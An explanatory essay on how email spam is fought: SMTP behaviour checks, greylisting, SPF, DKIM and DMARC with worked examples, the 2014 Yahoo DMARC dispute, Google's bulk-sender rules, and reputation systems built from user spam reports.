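A server can also refuse a message because the recipient does not exist. Spammers often guess addresses or work from old lists, and Alice's server can check each address against its list of users. If it refuses at the recipient command, it never receives the message and does not have to send a failure notice. Pagani and colleagues observe that servers typically make this check before greylisting. However, a spammer can learn from the replies which addresses are real.

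A server can also check for mistakes in how a machine uses SMTP. A bot may greet Alice's server with a name that cannot be right, such as the server's own. A proper sender waits for the server's greeting but a bot may not, so the server can delay its greeting for several seconds and drop any machine that starts without it. Stringhini and others, cited by Pagani and colleagues, found that botnets speak SMTP "dialects" distinct enough to tell one botnet from another.

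Administrators have to judge how strictly to apply these rules, because badly configured legitimate servers break them too. Klensin's specification forbids a server to refuse mail merely because the greeting name does not match the IP address. Fowler's *Greylisting algorithms after end of DATA* (2007) describes a small personal system whose greeting checks rejected nothing outright, although it did refuse recipient addresses with suspicious characters. Fowler was answering another administrator, who had a "feeling" that greeting checks and reliable blacklists could stop most spam early, but neither of them had measured this carefully.

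### Senders with proper mail servers

All of these checks make spam harder to send without examining what it advertises. Rewording a message does not help a bot that cannot reach port 25. To get past greylisting, a bot needs a queue, a second connection for each message, and an address that stays the same between attempts. Bots as short-lived as the Bobax machines would struggle to meet that last condition.

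None of these checks stops a spammer who uses a proper mail server. Rhyolite Software's *DCC Greylists* explains that greylisting depends on spam being sent through open proxies, botnets and other means that bypass such servers. Ordinary mail software on a rented server queues and retries messages automatically, and the server's address is not on the Policy Block List because it belongs to a data centre. A spammer can also send through port 587 with a stolen password, which malware on a home computer can often copy from the mail program. The spam then leaves through the provider's own relay, which greets correctly, retries on time, and also carries the mail of the provider's other customers.

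## Proving who sent a message with SPF, DKIM and DMARC

A spammer who runs a proper mail server can still write the name of Alice's bank in the From line, because SMTP accepts anything there. Three later standards let Alice's server detect the forgery. With the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), the owner of a domain lists the servers that may send its mail. With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the owner signs each message. Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC) requires the domain verified by SPF or DKIM to match the one in the From line and lets the owner tell receivers what to do with mail that fails.

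Engineers added SPF, DKIM and DMARC to an existing mail system. *Forward Pass* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2023) dates the first efforts to the early 2000s. Google was an early user of SPF and DKIM, according to Taylor and colleagues. A group of large companies including Yahoo, Google, Facebook and PayPal introduced DMARC in 2012.

### The records a bank publishes

Suppose the bank owns the domain bank.example and sends its mail from IP addresses that begin with 198.51.100. It adds three text entries to the domain name system, where any mail server can look them up:

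```
bank.example                 TXT  "v=spf1 ip4:198.51.100.0/24 -all"
mar._domainkey.bank.example  TXT  "v=DKIM1; k=rsa; p=MIIBIjANBgkq..."
_dmarc.bank.example          TXT  "v=DMARC1; p=reject;
                                   rua=mailto:reports@bank.example"
```

The SPF record lists the 256 addresses from 198.51.100.0 to 198.51.100.255, and "-all" means that mail from any other address fails the check. The DKIM record holds a public key, shortened here. The bank keeps the matching private key on its mail servers. Each key pair has a name, in this case "mar", so that the bank can use several at once.

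The bank uses "p=reject" in its DMARC record to ask receivers to refuse mail that uses its name and fails the checks. It could instead write "quarantine", which marks such mail as suspicious and usually sends it to the spam folder, or "none", which expresses no preference. The last part of the record gives an address where participating receivers send summaries, normally once a day, of the mail they saw under the bank's name. Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, the current text of the standard, think these reports may be more useful for finding the domain owner's own badly configured mail than for finding forgers.

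### One message through the three checks

The bank now sends Alice a statement.

1. **SPF.** The bank's server connects from 198.51.100.10 and gives an address at bank.example as the sender in the envelope. Alice's server looks up the SPF record for bank.example and finds the connecting address on the list. SPF passes for bank.example.
2. **DKIM.** Before sending, the bank's server computed a short digest of the body, which would change if anybody altered the text. It signed this digest and several headers, including the From line, with its private key. The signature travels in a header of its own, along with the domain and the name of the key. Alice's server fetches the public key and checks the signature. DKIM passes for bank.example.
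3. **DMARC.** Alice's server takes the domain from the From line, which is also bank.example, and looks up its DMARC record. It then compares the From domain with the domains from steps 1 and 2. They match, or in the standard's term they are "aligned", so DMARC passes.

One aligned domain is enough:

DMARC passes if (SPF passes and its domain aligns with the From domain) or (DKIM passes and its domain aligns with the From domain).

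By default the domains need only belong to the same organisation, so mail.bank.example aligns with bank.example. The owner can require an exact match, but Herr and Levine write that nearly all owners find the looser rule sufficient.

A spammer at 192.0.2.99 forges a message from the bank. SPF would fail if he put bank.example in the envelope, so he uses pills.example, a domain he owns, whose SPF record lists his server. He also signs the message with his own key for pills.example. SPF and DKIM both pass, because neither compares the domain it checks with the one in the From line. DMARC does compare them, and the message fails because its From line shows bank.example.

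Forwarded mail is harder to authenticate. Suppose Alice gave the bank her old university address, and the university forwards everything to her current one. The statement reaches Alice's server from the university's IP address, which isn't on the bank's list, so SPF fails. But the university hasn't changed the message, so the DKIM signature is still valid for bank.example and DMARC passes.

| Message | SPF passes for | DKIM passes for | From line | DMARC |
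|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine statement | bank.example | bank.example | bank.example | pass |
| Forged statement | pills.example | pills.example | bank.example | fail |
| Forwarded statement | none | bank.example | bank.example | pass |
| Forwarded statement, if the bank does not sign its mail | none | none | bank.example | fail |
| Spammer's own advertisement | pills.example | pills.example | pills.example | pass |

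The case in the fourth row is why Herr and Levine forbid domains with a reject policy from relying on SPF alone. They also warn about the "-all" in the sample record, because some receivers check SPF before the sender transmits the message and refuse it if SPF fails. Those receivers would refuse the forwarded statement without seeing its valid signature, and the refusal would not appear in the bank's reports.

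### What a pass is worth

The spammer's own advertisement passes SPF, DKIM and DMARC because he controls pills.example and can publish correct records for it as easily as the bank can for its domain. Herr and Levine state that a pass implies no judgement about the message or the domain's owner. DMARC also does not prevent a spammer from registering a name that looks like the bank's, or from putting the bank's name in the part of the From line meant for a person's name, next to his own address.

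Authentication gives receivers a name to which they can attach a reputation. If a receiver counted the spam under each From domain without authenticating the domain, the bank would take the blame for every forgery, and the forgers would benefit from the bank's good record. Counting only mail that passes DMARC prevents both, and Herr and Levine say explicitly that mail that fails should not affect the domain's reputation. The spammer then has to send under pills.example, which starts with no history and gets a bad reputation when recipients complain.

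A domain also avoids the problem of shared IP addresses, and the bank keeps its name when it moves to another mail company.

In 2007 Taylor and colleagues saw spammers respond to SPF and DKIM by moving to established free email services, whose outgoing mail was authenticated and came from a reputable domain.

### Using another domain's name despite the checks

Spam can also pass authentication under a domain that the spammer has no legitimate right to use.

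Spammers can get past these checks by replaying a DKIM signature. The signature covers the body and chosen headers but not the envelope, which holds the real recipients. A spammer can open an account with a well-regarded provider, send himself one advertisement, and then send the signed copy unaltered to a million people from any server. He can't pass SPF as the provider, but the signature is still valid and its domain matches the From line, so every copy passes DMARC. This is hard to fix within DKIM because legitimate forwarded mail relies on the same property. Signers can put an early expiry date on their signatures, and receivers can watch for a signature that appears too often. Both measures risk catching some honest mail, such as a message delayed in transit or one sent to a large mailing list.

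Liu and colleagues found another way to get forged mail past these checks by examining how 16 leading email providers and four mailing-list services forward mail. When Microsoft's Outlook forwarded a message, it copied the address in the From line into the envelope. Many organisations host their mail with Outlook and so list its servers in their SPF records. If an attacker forwarded a forged message through Outlook, it would reach the victim from a server on the organisation's list, with the organisation's domain in both places, so SPF passed and the domains aligned. With this and related weaknesses, an attacker could deliver forged mail to Gmail and other large providers in the name of tens of thousands of domains, including state.gov and washingtonpost.com. The researchers reported the problems to the providers.

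The third way needs only an overly broad SPF record. Herr and Levine write that many domain owners published extremely broad records because receivers enforced SPF laxly for years. If the bank lists the whole address range of a hosting company, a spammer who rents a server from that company passes SPF as the bank. The group that revised DMARC debated dropping SPF from it but did not reach agreement.

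### How many domains publish records

*Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of SPF records, cites earlier scans of the million most popular websites that found SPF on 44.9%, 47% and 54.1% of domains. These figures can't be read as a trend because the scans counted domains differently. The scan that found 47% excluded domains with no mail server entry, which have less reason to publish an SPF record. The earlier work also found mistakes in the records, such as an "ip4:" with no address after it.

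A record has no effect until receivers look it up. In April 2014, Virus Bulletin's *Yahoo's DMARC policy wreaks havoc among mailing lists* reported that very few of the spam filters in its tests checked DMARC. At about the same time, *Yahoo's bold move changing DMARC policy from report to reject*, a blog post from the messaging company Bird, claimed that DMARC protected 85% of mailboxes in the United States and 60% worldwide. Both can be true because a few large providers host most mailboxes.

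### Yahoo's reject policy and the mailing lists

In early April 2014, Yahoo changed its DMARC policy from "none" to "reject". John Levine, who later co-edited the revised standard, noticed when a member of his church's mailing list posted from her yahoo.com address. On his blog, *Internet and e-mail policy and practice*, he described a "blizzard of bounces" from Gmail, Hotmail, Comcast and Yahoo itself.

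When a Yahoo user posts to a mailing list, the list's server sends the message to the other members with the user's Yahoo address still in the From line. SPF cannot pass for yahoo.com because the mail comes from the list's server. Most lists also add a subject tag and a footer with unsubscribe instructions, which breaks the DKIM signature, so DMARC fails. According to Virus Bulletin, a provider such as Gmail then refuses the message, and the list software treats the recipient's address as invalid and removes it from the list. The people who lost their subscriptions were often not Yahoo users.

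In *DMARC from the perspective of the listadmin* (2014), an operator of small community lists wrote that about a third of the addresses on almost all his lists had started to bounce mail from Yahoo authors. He thought Gmail was still accepting it, but Levine had seen Gmail refuse it, so receivers may not have treated all lists alike. The Apache Software Foundation described the problem in *DMARC filtering on lists that munge messages* (June 2014). Roughly half of its lists altered messages in some way.

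Yahoo adopted its reject policy because criminals were sending its users messages that claimed to come from Yahoo's administrators, and after Yahoo drove them off its own servers they sent the same mail from outside. Levine, in CircleID's *Yahoo addresses a security problem by breaking every mailing list* (2014), sympathised but argued that Yahoo could have refused such mail at its own servers without involving everybody else's. His argument is strong for attacks on Yahoo's users, but the reject policy also helps protect Gmail users from messages forged to look as if they came from a friend's Yahoo address.

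Yahoo estimated that its strict DMARC policy affected about 30,000 services that send email, and thought adjusting to it was not very difficult. On a mailing list for network operators, a list owner compared the policy to an attack on his system. Laszlo (2014) replied that Yahoo did not want such messages and had made that clear. AOL adopted the same policy later that month. *Yahoo to expand use of strict DMARC policy* (2015), on the website of the DMARC group, credits the policy with immediately blocking millions of fraudulent messages. It acknowledges that some of the disruption had no quick fix, but says the affected uses made up a tiny percentage of the two companies' mail.

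Herr and Levine report that all mailing-list software now has a workaround for DMARC, which operators accept as a fact of life. Many lists put their own address in the From line, so the message passes DMARC under the list's domain, but recipients no longer see the author's address there. Engineers have spent a decade on better methods, including the Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), which lets a forwarder record the results of its own checks for the next server. None is in wide use.

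### The revised standard of 2026

In May 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued a revised version of DMARC. It is now a Proposed Standard, the first formal stage of standardization, while the 2015 version was only informational. Most of the mechanism is unchanged.

On the Yahoo dispute, the new text's position is that domains whose users might post to mailing lists should not publish a reject policy. Any that still want one should first spend at least a month at "none" and an equally long period at "quarantine". Receivers must not refuse a message solely because the domain's policy is reject. A receiver with no other information about the message must treat the policy as quarantine. Herr and Levine write that few receivers make any allowance for forwarded mail, and that it is "unlikely that any advice in this document will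 change that".

### The mandates

Google began requiring some form of authentication for all mail to Gmail in 2022. In October 2023 it announced stricter rules for bulk senders, those that send about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts, and Yahoo announced similar ones. Both sets of rules took effect in February 2024.

Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* sets out the current rules for bulk senders. A bulk sender must pass both SPF and DKIM, and at least one of the two must align with the From line. It must also publish a DMARC record, though a policy of "none" is sufficient. Marketing mail must offer one-click unsubscription, and the share of messages that users report as spam must stay below 0.3%. Google counts mail from a main domain and its subdomains together, and a domain that reaches the bulk-sender threshold once is permanently treated as a bulk sender. Forwarded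 and mailing-list messages do not have to align, but Google asks for ARC headers on them. ARC is not widely used.

Google tightened enforcement in steps. According to FXRM's *Google and Yahoo's 2024 bulk sender rules, two years on*, a post by the maker of a DMARC product, Google began by slowing down mail that broke the rules, and many senders did not notice for weeks. The worst affected included charities with old newsletter software and companies whose mail went through a reseller and carried a valid signature from the wrong domain. Microsoft adopted largely the same requirements for its consumer mailboxes in 2025. Since November 2025 Google has applied its rules more strictly, refusing some messages temporarily and others permanently.

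A company can comply with the mandates by publishing a DMARC policy of "none", which does not ask receivers to do anything about forged mail, so they may go on accepting forgeries of its name. Valimail, which sells DMARC services, says that most marketers chose this policy and did not ask for reports either. In its post *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, Valimail also counts 2.5 million domains that published new authentication or DMARC records in the first sixty days of 2024, including more than half a million of the top ten million domains.

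FXRM argues that the limit on spam reports probably did more good than the DKIM and DMARC requirements. Some companies discovered that at least 0.5% of their mail had been drawing complaints for years, and stopped writing to people who never responded. FXRM gives no data for this, but it is plausible, because the limit is the only one of these rules that depends on whether people want the mail.

### Why the reported falls do not measure spam

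Kumaran reported in October 2023 that Gmail users were receiving 75% fewer unauthenticated messages since the 2022 rule. According to Valimail, which cites a Forbes article, Google later reported a 65% reduction in unauthenticated messages under its bulk-sender rules, and 265 billion fewer of them in 2024.

These are large changes in how people send mail, but the number of unauthenticated messages can fall without anybody sending less spam. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Gmail users receive 1,000 unauthenticated messages, 600 of them newsletters and 400 spam. After the rule, the senders of 500 newsletters and 250 spam messages set up SPF and DKIM, with the spammers using domains of their own. The number of unauthenticated messages falls by 75%, to 250, but users receive as much spam as before. The real mixture is unknown. Some of the missing messages were probably forgeries that Gmail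 now refuses, and Kumaran says that the rule helped to block billions of malicious messages, but he does not give a percentage for spam.

The later figures also look smaller next to the number of messages Gmail blocks. If the 65% and the 265 billion describe the same change, unauthenticated mail fell from about 408 billion messages to about 143 billion, a difference of roughly 725 million a day. In 2023 Gmail was blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day, so even if all the missing messages had been spam, they would have equalled only about 5% of that. Google's 99.9% figure for spam itself is too coarse to show an effect from either rule.

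## Reputation scores built from user reports

Alice's server can use DMARC to check whether an advertisement really comes from pills.example, but not whether Alice wants it. Other recipients' judgements can help, because in a mailing to a million people somebody will have opened the message before Alice does. Engineers first used these early judgements to recognise further copies of a message, and later to score its sender.

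### Sharing fingerprints of known spam

Vipul Ved Prakash began to receive spam in 1996, while he was researching anonymous remailers, servers that hide who wrote a message. He wanted a defence that would work even if nobody could identify the sender. His program, Vipul's Razor, came out in 1998 and let the first few recipients of a spam message warn the rest. *Fighting Spam with Reputation Systems*, by Prakash and O'Donnell, explains the version later sold by Cloudmark, a company Prakash co-founded in 2001.

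1. Alice's mail software computes a fingerprint of each new message, a number 14 to 20 bytes long, and looks it up on a catalogue server that lists the fingerprints of known spam.
2. If the fingerprint is there, the software files the message as spam.
3. If it isn't, Alice sees the message. When she marks it as spam, her software sends the fingerprint to a nomination server.
4. Once enough trusted users have nominated the same fingerprint, the system adds it to the catalogue. Everybody else's software then files later copies as spam.

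The servers see only fingerprints, which keeps Alice's mail private and the traffic small.

Spammers respond by making each copy slightly different. An ordinary cryptographic hash, the usual way to compute a fingerprint, can't match these copies because changing one letter produces an entirely different number. Prakash and O'Donnell therefore look for fingerprints that many variants of a message share but wanted mail does not. These aims conflict, because a fingerprint based only on a message's language would cover every variant of an English advertisement but also most of Alice's other mail. Cloudmark used six unrelated methods at once, so a change that defeated one might not defeat the others.

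*Trusting Spam Reporters* (Zheleva, Kolcz and Getoor, 2009) names Razor and the Distributed Checksum Clearinghouse (DCC) as working systems that detect near-identical messages. The DCC counts copies instead of complaints. Mail servers send it checksums of the messages they receive, and a high count means that a message is bulk mail. The count doesn't show whether people want the message, so each receiver needs its own list of welcome newsletters.

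A fingerprint catalogue is a content classifier because it depends on a message's text, although people judge which messages are spam. It only has to recognise new copies of messages people have already reported, not predict what spammers will write next. In 2001, a worker at an Ottawa internet provider wrote in Slashdot's *Distributed Spam Detection* that Razor had stopped most of the company's incoming spam for two weeks without catching any valid mail. The trial was short and probably too early for many spammers to have tried to evade Razor.

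### Which reporters to believe

A system that lets anyone report spam also lets people falsely report legitimate mail, such as a competitor's newsletter. In March 2002 a member of a network operators' mailing list asked whether somebody could "poison" Razor's catalogue in this way. Kotsokalis (2002), in *vipul's razor*, suggested requiring more than four reports from different networks. That would stop one malicious person with one machine, but a botnet could send reports from many networks.

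Razor's developers used the reporters' past accuracy instead. According to ;login:'s *ISPadmin* (2005), reporters had to identify themselves before they could nominate a message. Cloudmark's *Reputation Based Approach for Efficient Filtration of Spam*, the company's own account, says the system began with a few hand-picked reporters and gave every newcomer a trust level of zero. When highly trusted people confirmed a report, one of the first people to make it received a small reward. Those who disagreed with the trusted majority lost trust, and the penalties were larger than the rewards.

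Cloudmark kept many details to itself, but Zheleva and colleagues published a system of the same kind. Trust T lies between 0 and 1. It changes as follows:

after an early report that others confirm: new T = T + α(1 − T)

after a "not spam" vote on a message the system holds to be spam: new T = T − βT

The constants α and β set how fast a reporter gains and loses trust. The system adds up the trust of everyone who reported a message, ignoring reporters whose trust is below a minimum, and blocks the message for all users if the sum passes a threshold.

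Suppose the minimum trust level is 0.5 and the blocking threshold is 2. Three reporters with trust levels of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 add up to 2.2, so their reports block the message for everybody, while reports from a thousand accounts opened yesterday add nothing to the total. If α is 0.1 and β is 0.5, a correct early report raises the third reporter's trust from 0.6 to 0.64. A wrong "not spam" vote would instead cut it from 0.6 to 0.3, below the minimum, and the reporter would need four rewards to get back above it.

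Zheleva and colleagues used 30 days of reports from a large email provider about spam that its existing filter had missed. The sample contained about 1.5 million reports a day but only about 6,800 distinct fingerprints, an average of about 220 reports each. A system that acted on the first few reliable reports could therefore have kept the message from many users, but it is hard to tell which early reports are reliable.

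People also disagree about what spam is. Soon after launch, Cloudmark found that the fingerprints of certain newsletters kept moving in and out of the catalogue, because some trusted users wanted the newsletters and others did not. The company changed the system to mark such fingerprints as contested and leave the decision to other methods.

### Gmail's score for sending domains

Prakash and O'Donnell doubted in 2005 that reputation would work as well for senders as for messages. The reputation of a domain or server covers everyone who sends through it, including people whose computers are infected. They expected sender reputation to identify very good and very bad senders, but to fail for large networks with a mix of users.

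Gmail's engineers built such a system anyway. *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (Taylor, 2006) describes how it scored each sending domain. To identify which domain had sent a message, Gmail used SPF and DomainKeys, a forerunner of DKIM. Few domains had adopted either, so when a domain had no SPF record, Gmail made a "best guess" about whether the domain was likely to send from that IP address. According to a reader's summary of the paper in Boston Linux & Unix's *Gmail's spam filtering* (2007), these methods identified the domain for 74% of wanted mail but only about 40% of spam.

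Gmail then scored each domain by how much of its mail was spam, from 0 for a domain that sends only spam to 100. It counted spam using users' clicks on the "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons and the filter's own classifications of past messages. Mail from a domain scoring below about 5 reportedly went to the spam folder, and mail from a domain above about 80 to the inbox. A statistical filter classified the rest. If a user had marked a sender as good or bad, that choice seems to have overridden the score for that user.

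*Email blackmail is unnecessary* (Buchheit, 2007) quotes Taylor's finding that spam domains scored around 0 and other domains between 90 and 100, with a "smattering" in between. eBay scored 98.2 on its DomainKeys-signed mail, high enough for that mail to go straight to the inbox. Many messages from the domains in between came from legitimate bulk senders with poor sending habits. Prakash and O'Donnell had predicted roughly this, but the middle group was small enough to leave to another filter.

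Taylor's evidence that the domains with scores near 0 were spammers is weaker than it looks. He argued that users would otherwise have rescued their messages from the spam folder and raised their scores, but a year later he and his colleagues wrote that many users hardly ever looked there. The argument is reasonably convincing for a sender with a million recipients, some of whom will look, but much less so for a club that writes to fifty people.

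This score can also explain only part of Gmail's success, because most spam had no domain to score. By the percentages in the summary, if 900 of a thousand messages were spam, Gmail could identify the domain for about 74 of the 100 wanted messages and 360 of the 900 spam messages. Gmail had to catch the other 540 spam messages, 60% of the total, some other way, such as by the reputation of the IP address, which Taylor and colleagues list among Gmail's sources in 2007. An identified domain also did not show that a message was wanted, since 360 of the 434 messages that had one, or 83%, were spam.

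### How a domain's score falls

Hearn describes the score as a moving average in which a user's report weighs much more than one of the filter's own verdicts. The following numbers are invented. Suppose Gmail updates the score after every thousand messages, and one user report counts as much as 50 automatic verdicts:

batch score = 100 × wanted / (wanted + spam + 50 × user reports)

new score = (old score + batch score) / 2

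A garden shop with a score of 90 buys a list of addresses and begins to send advertisements to strangers.

| Batch of 1,000 | Filter's verdict: wanted | Filter's verdict: spam | User reports | Batch score | Domain score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 20 | 50.0 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 400 | 600 | 16 | 22.2 | 46.1 |
| 3 | 100 | 900 | 8 | 7.1 | 26.6 |
| 4 | 20 | 980 | 1 | 1.9 | 14.3 |
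| 5 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.0 | 7.1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.0 | 3.6 |

The first batch goes straight to inboxes because the shop's score is above 80. Twenty people report it, and the score drops to 70. The statistical filter now examines the shop's mail and sends more of each batch to the spam folder as the score falls. After the sixth batch, the score is below 5 and Gmail no longer needs to examine the messages. It has taken 45 reports to stop the mailing, and 1,520 of the 6,000 messages have reached an inbox.

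Users stop reporting a sender's mail as spam once all of it goes to the spam folder, because they rarely see it. A low complaint rate can therefore mean either that recipients like the mail or that they don't see it. The filter's own classifications then keep the sender's reputation score low, and only users who open the spam folder and press "Not Spam" can raise it. Manual reports need so much weight because without them the filter would learn from its own mistakes.

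The formula also explains why newsletters get middling scores. If only five of every thousand recipients report each issue, the newsletter's score settles at 80.

The designer also has to choose how much weight the old score gets, which is one half in the example. If it were nine-tenths, the first batch would lower the shop's score only to 86, and the second thousand messages would also go to inboxes. Singaraju and Kang (2007) experimented with this choice in their own system, RepuScore. More weight on the past protects an honest sender who has one bad day, but it also lets a spammer with a good record reach inboxes for longer.

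### Scores for links and other features

Gmail later extended the same method beyond the sending domain. Hearn writes that Gmail calculated reputations for "features" of messages, such as the list of domains in a message's links. Google kept most of the other features secret.

Gmail also let bad scores spread between features that appeared in the same message. Suppose a botnet sends an advertisement that links to shop-a.example, and users report it. The link and the IP addresses of the bots that sent it get bad scores. If the spammer then changes the link to shop-b.example but reuses some of the bots, their bad scores spread to the new link, and from there to every other machine that sends it. To avoid the bad scores, the spammer has to simultaneously change every feature that Gmail scores, including those he doesn't know about. Hearn says this is especially hard for botnet operators, who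 lack precise control over the infected machines. He gives no figure for how much spam the spreading scores caught.

Scores have to update quickly because a filter must let through mail whose features are all new, or it would never find out whether people wanted that mail. A spammer can therefore use new domains and addresses until their scores fall. If he sends 10,000 messages a minute, an hour's delay lets him send 600,000 before he has to change anything. Gmail's first system calculated scores in large batches, which took hours. Google replaced it with one that updates them continuously across data centres around the world. Hearn thought that even a three-minute delay would be too slow.

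Early reports are also unreliable evidence about a new campaign. Hearn counts an unmarked message in the inbox as an implicit vote that it isn't spam. But many people never mark messages either way, as Taylor and colleagues point out, so if fewer than half the recipients report a new kind of spam, most copies look like wanted mail. Google used several rules of thumb to choose which unmarked messages to learn from.

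### New and small senders

Every reputation system has to give new senders a starting score. Singaraju and Kang point out that a high one lets a spammer escape a bad score by registering a new domain, while a low one stops an honest newcomer from getting mail delivered and so from building a record. They preferred to make senders earn a good score slowly and lose it quickly, since spammers' domains rarely last long.

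Providers test new senders by treating them somewhat worse. Word to the Wise, a consultancy on email delivery, describes two methods. Some providers limit how much mail a new sender can deliver while they work out whether it is a spammer. Others put some of the mail in the spam folder and watch whether recipients look for it and mark it "not spam". Greylisting also tests new senders, but at the connection, and a legitimate server passes by waiting. A sender whose mail goes to the spam folder depends on recipients, who may never open that folder. Word to the Wise says that senders who have lost their reputation at Gmail face an "uphill battle" for the same reason.

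A mistaken report also raises a small sender's complaint rate more than a large sender's. If a choir writes to 200 members and one of them presses the wrong button, its complaint rate is 0.5%, while the same mistake would hardly change eBay's. Small organisations are also more likely to share servers with strangers, and Prakash and O'Donnell warned that sharing makes each sender answerable for the others. Spreading scores may make this worse, because a newcomer to a server with a bad record inherits that record and has none of its own to offset it.

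In 2007, when five large internet providers planned to charge businesses for guaranteed delivery, Gmail's creator, Buchheit, argued that a good reputation system made the fee unnecessary. Non-profits, mailing lists and start-ups could earn reliable delivery through good sending habits and pay nothing. His argument concerned high-volume senders, though, and he regretted that Google did not publish its scores.

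Small receivers were also at a disadvantage, because a provider with a few thousand mailboxes doesn't see enough mail from most domains to judge them. In a comment under Buchheit's post, Justin Mason, a developer of the free filter SpamAssassin, wrote that the reputation systems of the time were proprietary and only the old blacklists were open to the public. Taylor had also hoped that a third party would offer a reputation system everyone could use. RepuScore was an attempt at this. Each organisation would send its scores to a central authority, which would count only the votes of organisations with good scores. Singaraju and Kang tested it on simulated logs and on 20 days of mail from five cooperating domains, too little to show how well it would work against determined spammers.

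By 2009 most large providers used sender reputation, according to *MAAWG Explains Messaging Reputation Assessment* (Dark Reading, 2009), an industry group's press release. Small operators can now get a local version in their mail software. Stalwart, a mail server program, records the past spam scores of each sender's IP address, network, domain and email address. It scores a new message first and then adjusts that score for the sender's history, whereas in Taylor's system the domain's score could decide whether a message was spam before any filter examined it.

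### Sham accounts that vote "not spam"

A reputation system based on reports needs many users, so a provider has to offer free accounts. Spammers can then open accounts, send their own spam to those accounts and press "Not Spam". Hearn writes that this was "not a theoretical problem" at Gmail. The main defence was to make it harder to open accounts in bulk.

Another defence is to make votes expensive to earn. In the system that Zheleva and colleagues designed, an account gains trust at most once a day, so a new one needs at least

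n = log(1 − minimum trust) / log(1 − α)

days before its reports count. With the values used earlier, a minimum of 0.5 and an α of 0.1, this is seven days. An α of 0.02 raises it to 35 days but delays honest newcomers just as long. During that time the spammer has to be among the first to report other people's spam, which helps everyone else.

The attacker also needs enough accounts to reach the threshold. With a threshold of 2, four accounts that had each just passed the minimum could block a legitimate newsletter. Raising the threshold to 200 would force the attacker to use about 400 accounts, but the system would also need more honest reports to stop real spam. Zheleva and colleagues concluded from simulations that the damage stays within reasonable limits unless the attacker holds most of the provider's accounts. They had to invent the attackers' behaviour because they assumed their real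 data contained no attackers.

In their published procedure, "not spam" votes can't unblock a message and only lower the voter's trust. This defeats the trick Hearn describes, but it also prevents honest users from correcting the system when it blocks something they want. In their data, the provider's users sent only about 30,000 "not spam" reports a day, a fiftieth of the number of spam reports, so there was much less evidence that mail was legitimate than that it was spam.

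### Complaint limits in 2025 and 2026

As of August 2026, Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards* show a sender part of its own reputation data, including quality ratings for its domains and IP addresses and the percentage of its messages that recipients mark as spam. Buchheit had hoped that Google would publish its reputation data, but a small mail provider still can't look up another sender's record.

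Google asks bulk senders to keep their daily rate of spam complaints below 0.1% and never to reach 0.3%. For a sender of 5,000 messages a day, these limits are five and fifteen complaints. Rates above 0.1% make it harder to reach the inbox, and the effect grows as the rate rises. A sender above 0.3% also loses access to Google's help with delivery problems until its rate has been below that limit for seven days in a row. Google does not promise to block all of a sender's mail at any fixed rate.

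Google also advises senders to increase their volume gradually, which fits a system that has to learn about a new sender from a small amount of mail before a large amount arrives. The rule on one-click unsubscription applies to marketing messages but not to transactional ones such as password resets, and recipients decide which kind a message is.

These limits are mainly useful for disciplining companies with something to lose. A spammer whose mail all goes to the spam folder may have a very low complaint rate, like the garden shop in the last two batches. A spammer can also abandon a domain with a high complaint rate, whereas an established company that did so would lose the name its customers know.

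### Reputation without reading the mail

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender and the recipient can read it. Hearn argued in 2014 that a reputation system like Gmail's could not work with mail encrypted this way. The provider needs to see all mail, wanted and unwanted, because a system that received only spam could not detect its mistakes.

To solve this, Alice's phone could decrypt each message, pick out the features and send a report. Hearn had several objections. The provider would learn from the reports which links Alice receives and from whom, which is much of what encryption is supposed to hide. The provider also couldn't check the reports. Spammers who vote for their own mail today must at least send it, but with encrypted mail they could invent "good mail" reports for messages that never existed. Companies could use false reports to damage their competitors.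 The software on Alice's phone would also reveal the secret features to any spammer who took it apart.

That last objection matters because Google was already giving up other benefits to protect this secrecy. Taylor and colleagues wrote that sorting the spam folder by score would encourage users to find and correct mistakes, but would also help spammers who regularly test whether their messages get through.

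Vipul's Razor is a partial answer because its software ran outside any central provider, its code was public, and it sent fingerprints instead of messages. Cloudmark's trust levels also make fake reports less useful, since the accounts that send them still have to earn trust. But Razor only recognises copies of mail that people have already reported. It can't connect a new link with an old IP address, and spammers can study public fingerprinting methods to learn how to change their messages to avoid a match.

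If the body is encrypted, the receiving server still sees the connecting IP address and the envelope, and it can authenticate the sending domain. It could keep scores for the IP address and the domain, and lower them when Alice presses "Report Spam". It would lose the links and other features hidden by encryption, along with the automatic verdicts that depend on them. By Taylor's figures for 2006, a score for the domain alone would have missed most spam, but far more mail is authenticated today.

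Hearn himself proposed attaching reputation to something that costs money. A sender would prove that he had given up some bitcoin, and receivers would build a score for that proof without needing to know who he was. He preferred this to a charge for each message, which would also fall on mailing lists and on companies whose bulk mail people want. A provider could slow down mail from a new credential until a few volunteers had looked at it.

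## What content classifiers did inside the mail filters

Gmail's sender scores depended on a classifier that examined each message. In the garden shop example, the 45 user reports counted as much as 2,250 automatic verdicts, and the classifier added 4,480 verdicts. It therefore supplied two-thirds of the evidence against the shop, and almost all of the evidence that came after the third batch, when users no longer saw most of the mail. A provider without a classifier would have had to score senders on user reports alone. This dependence is one reason to credit machine learning with containing spam.

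### Google's filter in 2007

Taylor and colleagues describe a filter with four main parts: rules that engineers wrote, rules that a learning program inferred, clustering of similar messages, and sender reputation. All incoming, outgoing and internal mail went through the system, and many of the parts overlapped.

The learning program worked from features, which are facts about a message that a computer can check. Any short run of words or letters, in any language, could be a feature. Even a modest email service could have millions of training messages and almost as many features. Google's program combined elements of logistic regression, which adds up weighted evidence to give a probability, with elements of decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests. Engineers still had to invent the features, but they no longer had to decide how much weight to give each one. The probabilities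 also let an operator set a different cut-off for each kind of mail. Taylor and colleagues suggested treating phishing more aggressively than advertisements, since it does more harm.

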